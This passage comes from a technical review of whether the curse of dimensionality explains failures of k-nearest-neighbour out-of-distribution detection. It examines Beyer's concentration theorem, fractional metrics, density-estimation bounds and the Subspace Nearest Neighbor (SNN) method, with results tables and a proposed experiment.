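Beyer and colleagues used simulations with a million data points and 1,000 queries to measure how quickly the effect grows with dimension. For uniform data in one dimension, the farthest point was on average about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. This ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude at 10 dimensions, and was only about four at 20. The correlated data with growing variances behaved almost the same as the uniform data. Beyer and colleagues concluded that nearest-neighbour queries can become unstable with as few as 10 to 20 dimensions, far fewer than in the feature vectors of image classifiers.

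They also tested real data, about 13,500 image colour histograms reduced from 256 dimensions to 64. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. When they used the distance to the 10th neighbour instead, the share of queries rose to 50%. They answered "perhaps" to the question of whether neighbours in this dataset are meaningful, and noted that the contrast in distances was much lower than one would expect from two or three dimensions.

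The same figures show how far real data can be from the independent case. For 13,500 points with 64 independent Gaussian coordinates, the median distance from almost any query would be only about 1.4 times the nearest distance. For the histograms, it was more than three times the nearest distance in 85% of queries. Beyer and colleagues warned against applying their theorem to all high-dimensional data, and named clustered data and data with few underlying dimensions as exceptions.

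Recent papers still address this concern. *DOD* (2025), which proposes an outlier detector for high-dimensional data, assumes that classical distance measures degrade severely in high dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) applies the argument to systems that fetch documents for a language model. When the nearest and farthest documents are almost equally distant, noise can change which ones the system retrieves. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) observe instead that vector databases work well in practice, and look for conditions that explain why. They build on a converse of Beyer's theorem, which states that the contrast between distances survives if their relative variance does not vanish.

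### Whether a different metric helps

Perhaps the trouble lies with Euclidean distance rather than with dimension. Euclidean distance belongs to a family of metrics with a parameter $q$:

$$L_q(x,y)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}|x_i-y_i|^q\Big)^{1/q}$$

Setting $q=2$ gives Euclidean distance, and $q=1$ gives Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. Larger values of $q$ give more weight to the coordinates that differ most.

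Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, noticed that Beyer's result concerns the relative difference between the farthest and nearest distances, not the absolute one. They proved that for $m$ independent coordinates with the same distribution, the absolute difference in $L_q$ distance scales as $m^{1/q-1/2}$. It grows as $\sqrt{m}$ for Manhattan distance ($q=1$), stays roughly constant for Euclidean distance ($q=2$) and shrinks to zero for $q\ge3$. The relative difference still vanishes for Manhattan and Euclidean distance because the nearest distance grows faster than the absolute difference, as $m$ for Manhattan and $\sqrt{m}$ for Euclidean.

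A year later, the same three researchers studied the relative contrast, $(D_{\max}-D_{\min})/D_{\min}$. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) showed that for uniform data it falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for every $q$. The choice of $q$ changes only the constant factor, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{2q+1}$. Manhattan distance therefore has about 1.29 times the contrast of Euclidean distance, the same gain as keeping Euclidean distance and removing 40% of the dimensions. In the paper's simulations with ten points in 20 dimensions, Manhattan distance had higher contrast than Euclidean distance in 97.1% of trials.

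They then recommended "fractional" metrics, with $q$ below 1, and tested them. On artificial data with six clusters in 20 dimensions, k-means clustering put about 99% of points in the right cluster with $q=0.3$, compared with 89% with Euclidean distance. On a dataset of musk molecules, they counted the nearest neighbours that shared the query's class. The count was 405 for Euclidean distance, 683 for Manhattan distance and 998 for $q=0.1$, compared with 140 for randomly chosen neighbours.

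A broader test did not reproduce this advantage. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, confirmed that smaller $q$ gives higher contrast. But they found no statistically significant difference between $q=0.5$, 1 and 2 when they classified items by their 11 nearest neighbours on 37 two-class problems from 25 databases.

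Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) then settled much of the theory in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*. They proved that for a broad class of distributions with independent coordinates, including the uniform data of 2001, vector lengths concentrate exponentially fast in the number of dimensions, at a rate that no choice of $q$ can push towards zero. The exception is when coordinates are exactly zero with positive probability. For very small $q$, the sum of the coordinates' $q$-th powers is then nearly a count of the non-zero coordinates, which varies from vector to vector. Networks often produce exact zeros, but their features are not independent, and in the simulations by Tyukin and colleagues, replacing the zeros with 0.001 was enough to restore concentration.

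These results partly support the view, since they show that changing the metric does not easily solve the problem. But Mirkes and colleagues also found that more contrast did not make neighbours more useful, so low contrast alone may not explain why a distance fails. Picking a better metric is harder still for OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the best metric depends on the OOD data, which are not available in advance.

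### From database search to OOD detection

Ghosal and colleagues brought the argument to OOD detection. They restate Beyer's result as a limit in which the relative contrast vanishes, without the condition on the relative variance, and illustrate it with a calculation. Suppose 50,000 points are spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length one in 2,048 dimensions. How large a smaller cube does it take to hold ten of them? It needs a share of 10/50,000 of the volume, so its side $s$ has to satisfy

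$$s^{2048}=\frac{10}{50{,}000},\qquad s\approx0.9958$$

A neighbourhood of ten points thus spans 99.6% of the range of every coordinate. Ghosal and colleagues write that it covers the entire feature space. That is true of each coordinate separately, but by construction the small cube fills only 0.02% of the volume and leaves out 49,990 of the points. The calculation shows that neighbours in such data are far apart, but not that an unfamiliar input would be as close to its neighbours as a familiar one.

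Their main theoretical argument concerns density, meaning how thickly the ID data fill a region of feature space. A k-NN distance can serve as an estimate of density. If the ball around $z$ that reaches the k-th neighbour is small, the data are dense there. The estimator divides the approximate share of points in the ball by the ball's volume:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k-1}{N\,V\big(B(z,r_k(z))\big)}$$

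Here $N$ is the number of training points and $V$ the volume of the ball $B$ with centre $z$ and radius $r_k(z)$. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, proved that the expected error, summed over the whole space, is at most a constant times

$$\Big(\frac{k}{N}\Big)^{1/m}+k^{-1/2}$$

The second term is sampling noise, which falls as the ball contains more points. The first term arises because the estimator averages the density over the ball, which blurs any variation inside it. A ball holding a share $k/N$ of the data has a radius roughly proportional to $(k/N)^{1/m}$, which is large even for a tiny share when the dimension $m$ is high.

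Zhao and Lai also proved a lower bound on estimation error that gives the view its best theoretical support. For the hardest densities in the class they consider, every estimator has an error of at least a constant times $N^{-1/(m+2)}$. Halving this bound takes $2^{m+2}$ times as much data, which is more than $10^{103}$ times as much in 342 dimensions. Without further structure in the data, nobody can estimate a density accurately in a space with that many dimensions.

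Ghosal and colleagues use the upper bound as follows. They choose a density level and call the region above it $\mathcal{Z}_{in}$ and the region below it $\mathcal{Z}_{out}$. The true gap $\Delta(m)$ is the average density of inputs in the first region minus the average in the second, and $\hat\Delta(m)$ is the same gap computed from the estimated densities. The estimated gap can fall short of the true one only if the estimator errs in at least one region. Adding the two average errors gives

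$$\Delta(m)-\hat\Delta(m)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\hat p-p|}{\min\big(P(\mathcal{Z}_{in}),\,P(\mathcal{Z}_{out})\big)}$$

Inserting the bound of Zhao and Lai for the numerator yields their theorem:

$$\hat\Delta(m)\;\ge\;\Delta(m)-O\!\left(\Big(\frac{k}{N}\Big)^{1/m}+k^{-1/2}\right)$$

The error term grows with $m$. Ghosal and colleagues reason that if the true gap stays about the same, the estimated gap is likely to shrink towards zero, making ID and OOD inputs indistinguishable. But too small a space loses information that separates the two groups, which lowers $\Delta(m)$ itself, so they expect an intermediate dimension to work best.

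### Limits of the density bound

The theorem gives a lower bound, which can fall even if the quantity it bounds does not. If a student's guaranteed minimum mark drops from 60 to 20, the actual mark may still be 90. The error term does not drive the estimated gap to zero either, because with $k$ and $N$ fixed, $(k/N)^{1/m}$ never exceeds 1, however many dimensions there are.

The bound also involves no OOD data, because $\Delta(m)$ compares an average over typical ID inputs with an average over rare ones. Applying it to detection requires assuming that OOD inputs fall where ID inputs are rare. The derivation divides the error by the smaller of the two regions' probabilities. If the density level is set so that 95% of ID inputs fall in the dense region, that probability is 0.05 and the error is multiplied by 20, a factor that the $O(\cdot)$ notation omits.

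Zhao and Lai's bound requires the density to occupy a bounded region, stay above some positive minimum throughout it and change no faster than a fixed rate. The positive minimum fits OOD detection poorly, because detection depends on regions where the ID density is close to zero. Zhao and Lai show that the summed error of this estimator is infinite for distributions with unbounded tails, such as the Gaussian, and they modify the estimator to fix this.

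Comparing the gap across dimensions is also a problem, because density is probability per unit of volume and the unit changes with $m$. A uniform distribution on a cube with sides of one half has density $2^m$, which is about $4\times10^{25}$ in 85 dimensions and $9\times10^{102}$ in 342. The assumption that $\Delta(m)$ stays nearly constant as $m$ changes therefore has no clear meaning, and a smaller gap in one space than in another does not indicate worse detection.

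A detector mainly has to rank inputs, not estimate their densities. For a given $k$, $N$ and $m$, the estimated density is a decreasing function of the k-NN distance, so scoring inputs by either one gives the same ranking, FPR95 and AUROC. *OODD* (2025) uses the same principle when it replaces Euclidean distance between normalised vectors with cosine similarity, which leaves every decision unchanged. Density estimates can all be wrong by the same factor of a million and still rank inputs perfectly. The volume of a ball grows as the $m$-th power of its radius, so an input whose k-NN distance is 1% larger has an estimated density 2.3 times lower in 85 dimensions and 30 times lower in 342.

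### Contrast within one query and between queries

A related objection applies to Beyer's theorem, which compares the distances from one query to different data points. The k-NN detector instead compares the k-th distances of different inputs, and it doesn't matter which training image is nearest. If all training points were equally far from any given input, but 10% farther from OOD inputs than from ID ones, the detector would separate OOD from ID inputs perfectly, even though a search engine could not pick out a nearest point.

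Concentration can even help detection, because it reduces the random variation that hides a difference in average distance between ID and OOD inputs. Suppose individual distances are normally distributed and OOD inputs lie 10% farther away on average. A random OOD distance then exceeds a random ID distance about 63% of the time if the relative spread is 22%, as for ten Gaussian coordinates, and about 97% of the time if it is 3.8%, as for 342 coordinates.

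A defender of this view can reply that the 10% difference may not persist as dimensions are added. If the theorem's condition holds for a mixture of ID and OOD queries, the relative difference between the two groups must shrink toward zero. Detection then depends on whether that difference shrinks faster than the random variation, which depends on how much the added coordinates help separate the groups, not on the number of dimensions alone.

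### From 342 dimensions to 85

We can also check the arguments against SNN, the remedy that Ghosal and colleagues propose. In their CIFAR experiments, 85 of the 342 features contribute to each class score, and SNN uses $k=20$ neighbours among 50,000 training images. If limiting the features in this way amounted to reducing the space from 342 dimensions to 85, the quantities in their arguments would change as follows.

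| Quantity | 342 dimensions | 85 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the cube that holds 10 of 50,000 uniform points | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| First error term, $(k/N)^{1/m}$ | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Both error terms together | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Worst-case limit for any estimator, $N^{-1/(m+2)}$ | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Relative spread of distances, independent Gaussian coordinates | 3.8% | 7.7% |

By the first four measures, 85 dimensions are almost as bad as 342. The cube still spans 90% of each coordinate's range, and the dimension would have to fall to about 12 for its side to shrink to one half. The two error terms together fall by about 5%.

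These error terms leave out a constant that depends on dimension. In Zhao and Lai's proof, the first term is multiplied by a factor that involves the volume of a ball of radius one. This factor is about 4.5 in 342 dimensions and 2.3 in 85, so the change in the factor alone would roughly halve the first term if the density's minimum and maximum rate of change stayed the same. But both change, because a density in 85 dimensions is a different function in different units. The bound therefore gives no numerical prediction in either direction.

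The last row favours the view more, since quartering the dimensions doubles the relative spread. But the doubling assumes independent coordinates, and Mirkes and colleagues found that this kind of contrast is a poor guide to how well nearest-neighbour methods work. Neither the cube nor the density bound gives a reason to expect a gain as large as the 16-point fall in average FPR95 that Ghosal and colleagues measured.

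## The proposed remedy: training a network on a subspace of its features

Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), which Ghosal and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2024, changes how a network learns its features but not the distance calculation. During training, each class score uses only a fixed number of features, the ones that most strongly support that class. The detector then applies the k-NN method of Sun and colleagues to the trained network. SNN lowered false positives considerably in Ghosal and colleagues' tests, but it is harder to establish that it did so by lowering the dimension.

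### Class scores from the largest products

Where an ordinary last layer adds up all the products of features and class weights, SNN adds up only the $s$ largest:

$$f_c(x)=b_c+\max_{R}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}R_j\,w_{c,j}\,h_j(x)$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, and $R$ is a mask, a list of $m$ zeros and ones with exactly $s$ ones. The best mask always keeps the $s$ largest products, so there is no need to search through the more than 10<sup>81</sup> ways to choose 85 features out of 342. The rest of the training is standard, with gradient descent adjusting the whole network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

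The relevance ratio, $s/m$, is the share of features that each class keeps. Ghosal and colleagues let the choice of features vary by class because the relevant features differ between classes. A tail and a nose help identify a dog but may be irrelevant to a bird, while a screen is evidence for both a laptop and a television.

The mask also determines which weights learn from an image. For the weight between feature $j$ and class $c$, the gradient of the loss is

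$$(p_c-y_c)\,R_{c,j}(x)\,h_j(x)$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the product is not among the $s$ largest, $R_{c,j}(x)$ is zero and the image has no effect on that weight. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, still applies. With the settings that Ghosal and colleagues used for DenseNet-101, weight decay alone would shrink a weight that was never selected by a factor of more than 100 million in the first 50 of the 100 passes through the data. A low relevance ratio therefore tends to leave each class with few weights of any size.

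### A worked example with five features

Suppose a network has five features and two classes, and each class keeps $s=2$ products. An image has the features (4, 1, 2, 0, 3).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of all | Sum of two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "dog" | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | | |
| Products for "dog" | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Weights for "bird" | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
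| Products for "bird" | −4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

"Dog" keeps features 1 and 2, and "bird" keeps features 3 and 5. If the image shows a dog, a training step raises the two selected weights for "dog" and lowers the two selected weights for "bird". The other six weights don't change, except through weight decay.

The mask depends on the image as well as the class. For a second image with features (1, 3, 1, 0, 4), the products for "dog" are 1, 6, −1, 0 and 2, so "dog" now keeps features 2 and 5. SNN therefore has no single subspace that all inputs share. In the first image, two classes together use four of the five features. With 100 classes that each keep 85 of 342 features, nearly every feature could matter to some class. If each class's features were picked at random, the chance that no class would keep a given feature would be less than one in a trillion.

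The mask can also remove evidence against a class, an effect that has little to do with dimension. In the example, the ordinary sum favours "dog", but the sum of the two largest products favours "bird", because the mask removes the −4 that counted against "bird". DenseNet's final features are never negative, so a product is negative only if its weight is. Whenever a class has at least 85 positive products, its SNN score contains no evidence against the class. A network trained with this score has to learn features that work without such evidence.

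### The distance still uses every feature

At test time, SNN applies the k-NN detector to the whole feature vector. In the example, the first image's vector has length $\sqrt{30}\approx5.48$ and becomes (0.73, 0.18, 0.37, 0, 0.55) after normalisation. The distance is computed from all five numbers, including those not used for "dog" or "bird".

The PyTorch code in Ghosal and colleagues' appendix matches this definition. It replaces the last linear layer with one that multiplies features by weights and sums the largest products for each class. The layer outputs only these class scores, so the feature vector that reaches the detector still has 342 entries.

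The masks can therefore affect detection only through the features that the earlier layers learn. If training made many features nearly constant, the distance would behave as if it had fewer dimensions. But sparse weights do not guarantee this. Suppose each of 100 classes relied on three features of its own. About 99% of the weights would be zero, yet the feature vectors could still vary in 300 dimensions. Ghosal and colleagues plotted the learned weights for four relevance ratios between 1 and 0.05 and concluded that a lower ratio reduces the dimension of the subspace. However, the k-NN distance depends on the features, which such plots do not show.

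### Results from 2023

The main experiment used CIFAR-100 as ID data and DenseNet-101 as the network, with SNN keeping 85 features per class. It compared SNN with k-NN on a DenseNet-101 trained in the ordinary way. The table also includes the energy score of the ordinary network.

| OOD dataset | k-NN FPR95 | SNN FPR95 | Energy score FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 23.54% | 11.56% | 87.94% |
| LSUN, cropped | 66.59% | 24.43% | 13.81% |
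| LSUN, resized | 37.83% | 19.19% | 35.82% |
| iSUN | 32.83% | 21.21% | 40.75% |
| Textures | 28.58% | 22.93% | 84.38% |
| Places365 | 93.92% | 88.17% | 79.91% |
| Average | 47.21% | 31.25% | 57.07% |

SNN improved on k-NN for all six datasets, but by very different amounts. Cropped LSUN, where the energy score was better than SNN, accounts for 44% of the total improvement. Without it, the average would fall from 43.3% to 32.6%, which is still a large gain. On Places365, SNN accepted 88% of the OOD images, not much better than the 95% that random scores would give. Generalized ODIN, which computes each class score as a ratio of two learned quantities, came closest to SNN on average, with an FPR95 of 44.08%.

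With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the average over the same six datasets fell from 18.50% to 14.99%. Ghosal and colleagues also ran one near-OOD test, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. FPR95 fell from 58.34% for k-NN to 50.10% for SNN, but the energy score, a much simpler method, had 50.64% on the ordinary network. SNN and the energy score are effectively tied, since SNN's results varied by about 1.1 points between training runs.

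Ghosal and colleagues also trained ResNet-101 from scratch on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with images 224 pixels square. They trained it with the masks, at a relevance ratio of 0.35, and without them, and used $k=200$. SNN had a lower FPR95 than k-NN on all four OOD datasets: Places365, Textures, iNaturalist and SUN, another collection of scenes.

They also replaced k-NN with Mahalanobis distance on the SNN-trained networks. Average FPR95 fell from 44.55% to 34.68% on CIFAR-10, but only from 56.93% to 55.05% on CIFAR-100, where k-NN had improved by 16 points. One possible reason is that SNN makes irrelevant features vary less, which helps k-NN directly, while Mahalanobis distance scales those features back up. This explanation is at best incomplete, because it doesn't fit well with the ten-point improvement on CIFAR-10.

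### Accuracy, calibration and training time

Restricting the features did not reduce classification accuracy. With SNN, accuracy was 75.59% on CIFAR-100 and 94.15% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.14% and 94.03% with ordinary training.

SNN also improved calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, SNN reduced the error from 15.1% to 5.8% with the usual cross-entropy loss, and from 7.8% to 2.7% with label smoothing, which itself discourages overconfidence. The reductions on CIFAR-10 were smaller, from 5.6% to 4.4% without label smoothing and from 3.9% to 3.8% with it. Calibration doesn't involve distances between feature vectors, so these gains suggest that SNN does more to the classifier than make neighbours more meaningful.

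Training on CIFAR-100 took 1.89 hours instead of 2.25, a saving of 16%. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to updating only the selected weights. The saving probably has another source, because the last layer has just 34,200 weights, a small part of the network, and the printed code does more computation there than an ordinary layer would. It stores every product of a feature and a weight before picking the largest. For a batch of 64 images, that is about 2.2 million numbers, where an ordinary layer outputs 6,400 scores. For a network with 2,048 features and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a batch of 256 images would need about 2 gigabytes for the products alone.

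### Removing weights after training

An alternative that takes less compute is to train the network normally and discard weights afterwards. DICE, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, ranks the last layer's weights by how much they contribute to the class scores on ID data. It keeps the top-ranked weights and computes the energy score from the reduced outputs. In the CIFAR comparisons, DICE removed 90% of the weights.

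| Test | Energy score | DICE | SNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, six OOD datasets | 57.07% | 49.72% | 31.25% |
| CIFAR-10, six OOD datasets | 28.40% | 20.83% | 14.99% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 50.64% | 58.60% | 50.10% |

Removing weights improved average far-OOD detection but worsened detection on the near-OOD test. It also lowered CIFAR-100 classification accuracy to 68.65%, although a system can avoid that loss by classifying with the full set of weights and using the reduced set only for detection.

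Ghosal and colleagues conclude that learning a subspace during training works better than imposing sparsity afterwards. The figures support that as a practical recommendation, but the two methods also use different scores, with DICE's based on class outputs and SNN's on distances. Using k-NN scores for both would not help, because removing weights from the last layer of a finished network leaves every feature vector, and so every k-NN distance, unchanged. The masks can change the distances only if they are applied while the network is still learning its features.

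### Evidence about the cause

Ghosal and colleagues varied the relevance ratio on CIFAR-100 from 0.05 to 0.75, or from 17 to 256 features per class. Every setting beat ordinary k-NN. The best ratio was 0.25, and the smallest was noticeably worse. They take this as support for their density bound, which led them to expect an intermediate dimension to work best.

The curve has other explanations, though. Almost any method that restricts a classifier will fail if the restriction is too severe, and 17 features per class may be too few to learn good features from. The result at the other end of the curve, where a ratio of 0.75 leaves each class 256 of its 342 features, is harder to reconcile with the curse of dimensionality. Even if SNN removed the other 86 features from the distance, the relative spread of distances for independent Gaussian coordinates would rise only from 3.8% to 4.4%.

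The more informative experiments hold the number of features fixed and vary which ones the network uses. In the next table, the first row is the ordinary network, the next three use 85 features per class, and the last three use forms of dropout, which switches off some features or weights during training. All seven use k-NN distance for detection.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
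| Ordinary | 47.21% | 85.27% |
| 85 largest products (SNN) | 31.25% | 90.76% |
| 85 random features | 42.21% | 84.97% |
| 85 smallest products | 63.96% | 80.82% |
| Adaptive dropout | 51.39% | 81.57% |
| Unit dropout | 62.98% | 81.40% |
| Targeted dropout | 69.15% | 79.80% |

FPR95 ranged from 31% to 64% with the same number of features per class, so the number alone does not determine how well the distances work. Random selection is the closest test of reducing only the number of features, and it lowered FPR95 by five points but made AUROC slightly worse. Choosing features by relevance lowered FPR95 by another eleven points.

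The 85 smallest products are the most negative ones, which are the strongest evidence against a class. In the worked example, the ablation would keep the −4 for "bird". Ghosal and colleagues describe the smallest products as the least relevant features, which is misleading because an irrelevant feature has a product near zero. The ablation therefore compares evidence for a class with evidence against it, and shows little about what happens when a network relies on irrelevant features.

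All three forms of dropout did worse than ordinary training, which rules out the explanation that any interference with the features during training would help. The details of training also matter a great deal. Unit dropout and random selection both ignore randomly chosen features, but their FPR95 values differ by more than 20 points.

Part of the gap between SNN and k-NN might come from the number of neighbours. SNN used $k=20$ on CIFAR-100, while the k-NN baseline used $k=200$, the value Sun and colleagues recommended. Ghosal and colleagues chose $k$ and the relevance ratio for SNN by testing 48 combinations on images of Gaussian noise and keeping the one with the highest AUROC. On CIFAR-100, the ratio chosen this way, 0.25, was also the best on the real test sets, even though noise looks nothing like a house number or a street scene. They also report that SNN's performance is fairly stable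 for moderate $k$, so $k$ probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

### A smaller gain on longer vectors

If many dimensions were the main problem, SNN should help more on a network with longer feature vectors. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, six times as many as DenseNet-101, and ordinary k-NN did worse on it, with an FPR95 of 53.05% on CIFAR-100. SNN lowered this by only seven points, to 46.01%, even though it cut the features per class twentyfold, to 102, compared with fourfold on DenseNet-101.

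This is only weak evidence against the dimensional explanation, because the two networks differ in much more than the length of their feature vectors. Ghosal and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with a fifth of the weight decay and twice the batch size they used for DenseNet-101. With the same learning rates, weight decay alone would shrink an unselected weight by a factor of about seven in ResNet-50 over the first 50 passes, and by a factor of more than 100 million in DenseNet-101. A fair test would change the number of features within one architecture and keep everything else the same.

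The curse of dimensionality depends on the intrinsic dimension of the features, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, rather than on the number of entries in each vector. Appending a thousand zeros to every feature vector, for example, would leave all distances unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues do not report the intrinsic dimension for any of their networks.

The number of dimensions a network uses may already be low without SNN. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) draws on the theory of neural collapse, which describes classifiers trained with cross-entropy until they fit the training data almost perfectly. In the limit, the features of each class shrink to a single point, and the class means spread out evenly. For ten classes, those means span only nine dimensions, far fewer than the 85 features that SNN allows each class on CIFAR-10. Real networks do not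 reach this limit, but they move toward it, so it is unsafe to assume that an ordinary network uses 342 dimensions and an SNN-trained network 85.

Training can also change k-NN distances drastically without removing any features. *GEODE* (2026) examined a training method called PFS, which pushes the features of OOD inputs out of the directions that the classifier reads. It succeeded in moving 92.7% of their squared length into other directions, yet the AUROC of k-NN was 14.38%, which means that OOD inputs usually looked more familiar than ID ones. *GEODE* explains this with Pythagoras's theorem. If an ID vector of length $r_{\text{id}}$ is at right angles to an OOD vector of length $r_{\text{ood}}$, then

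$$d^2=r_{\text{id}}^2+r_{\text{ood}}^2$$

The distance depends only on the two lengths and does not indicate which ID examples the OOD input resembles. A large change in k-NN performance therefore does not prove that the dimension has changed.

### Later comparisons with SNN

Two papers from the University of Central Florida have since used SNN as a baseline. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Al Azad, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025) compared SNN with k-NN on a network trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. This is a stronger baseline than the k-NN baseline of 2023. Both methods used DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-100.

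| OOD dataset | SNN, Ghosal and colleagues | SNN, Al Azad and colleagues | Contrastive k-NN, Al Azad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 11.56% | 14.95% | 20.71% |
| LSUN | 24.43% | 26.00% | 21.87% |
| iSUN | 21.21% | 45.37% | 48.42% |
| Textures | 22.93% | 24.04% | 27.34% |
| Places365 | 88.17% | 85.24% | 90.53% |
| FashionMNIST | – | 24.68% | 11.33% |

(The 2023 LSUN figure is for the cropped version.) SNN's results are within about three and a half points of the earlier ones on four of the five shared datasets, but its FPR95 on iSUN more than doubled. Over all six datasets, SNN averaged 36.05% and contrastive k-NN 36.70%, so most of SNN's earlier lead was gone. Without FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures that was not in the 2023 tests, SNN would lead by 2.7 points.

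A network trained without masks can thus perform nearly as well as SNN. This favours the explanation that SNN works mainly by organising features better, though contrastive training could conceivably lower the intrinsic dimension too.

The comparison has flaws. Two other baselines, CIDER and SSD+, had average AUROCs of 29.80% and 52.41% on CIFAR-100, so something probably went wrong when Al Azad and colleagues trained or scored those networks. On CIFAR-10, SNN's FPR95 and AUROC for SVHN and Textures also match the 2023 figures to the second decimal place, so Al Azad and colleagues may have copied those results instead of running SNN again.

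Al Azad and colleagues propose PRISM, which also trains with a subspace. It converts the features into several vectors of class probabilities and joins them into one. For CIFAR-100, joining two such vectors gives 200 entries. Under PRISM's assumptions, the joined vectors of ID inputs lie in a subspace of only 100 dimensions, and an extra loss term penalises any part outside it. Adding this penalty lowered average FPR95 from 37.68% to 33.60%. Like SNN, PRISM then measures k-NN distance on the full penultimate feature vector. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, the two methods performed almost equally, at about 44.4% for PRISM and 44.6% for SNN.

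They criticise SNN, arguing that there are infinitely many possible subspaces, which makes it hard to find the best one consistently. This is wrong for a fixed network, because the number of masks is finite and sorting the products finds the best one exactly. The criticism is stronger for training as a whole, since the features change along with the masks and different runs may end with different masks.

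*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) tested SNN on training data with wrong labels, again comparing it with contrastively trained k-NN.

| Training data | SNN FPR95 | Contrastive k-NN FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 22.60% | 21.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels changed | 36.05% | 33.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% changed | 37.59% | 36.38% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% changed | 65.99% | 49.70% |
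| CIFAR-100N, errors by human annotators | 43.15% | 43.20% |
| Animal-10N, errors by human annotators | 31.43% | 70.44% |

SNN was slightly worse or level in four of the six cases, much worse in one and far better on Animal-10N. It has no consistent advantage here over a good alternative way to train the features. The table also shows how much the baseline varies between papers by overlapping groups. SNN's average for CIFAR-10 with correct labels was 15.85% in the PRISM paper and 22.60% in this one, on the same six datasets and architecture.

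### An experiment that would separate the explanations

SNN trains the network differently and uses fewer dimensions, but the 2023 experiments never varied these two changes independently. A suitable experiment would test each of two training methods with each of two ways of measuring distance.

| | Distance on all features | Distance on a common subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.21% | untested in 2023 |
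| SNN training | 31.25% | untested in 2023 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) could supply the common subspace, which SNN's own masks cannot do because they differ from class to class and image to image. PCA finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and both networks could use their leading 85, 40 or 20 directions. If high dimension is the main cause of k-NN's errors, computing the distance on only those directions in the ordinary network should recover much of the 16-point gain without retraining. If training is the main cause of the gain, the ordinary network should stay near 47% and the SNN-trained network near 31%, whichever distance the detector uses.

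Using a reduced distance with an ordinary network has precedents. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) attributed the difficulty of modelling deep features to the curse of dimensionality. It projected the features of a finished network onto a lower-dimensional subspace, fitted a probability distribution to each class there and scored new inputs by their likelihood. But it also proposed a second score, the reconstruction error, which is the distance between a feature vector and its projection and so depends on exactly the part of the vector that the projection discards. If PCA fails in the experiment, the reason could therefore be either that dimension was never the problem or that the discarded directions held useful information. *Activation Subspaces for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) gives some reason to take the second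 explanation seriously, since it found a use for directions that hardly affect the classifier's output.

Recent work has also combined trained subspaces with a score computed in them. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a network together with two low-dimensional subspaces, one for ID features and one for features of auxiliary outliers, which are extra images that stand in for OOD data. At test time, their method, RecOE, projects the normalised and centred feature vector onto each subspace and subtracts one squared reconstruction error from the other:

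$$S(x)=E_{\text{aux}}(x)-E_{\text{in}}(x)$$

An ID input should fit the ID subspace well and the outlier subspace badly, which gives it a high score. RecOE therefore uses subspaces at test time, as SNN's name might suggest SNN does, but it cannot fill the empty cell in the table. It also needs outlier images during training and replaces k-NN distance with a different score, so comparing it with SNN would not isolate the effect of using subspaces at test time.

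A convincing version of the experiment would use the same rule to choose $k$ for every cell, train each network several times and measure the intrinsic dimension of the features. It should also include networks trained by other methods, such as contrastive learning, and tuned to have the same intrinsic dimension as SNN. Similar false-positive rates across all these networks would strongly support the dimensional explanation. If the rates still differed as widely as those of the three 85-feature networks in the 2023 ablation, the differences would have to come from what the features represent.

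## The view that irrelevant dimensions, not many dimensions, do the harm

The second view is that distances fail because of extra coordinates that add only noise, not those that help to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Much of the case for it comes from research on databases and on outliers, the unusual records in a dataset. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, objected that researchers use "curse of dimensionality" indiscriminately for distance concentration, irrelevant attributes and slow computation.

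### A converse to Beyer's theorem

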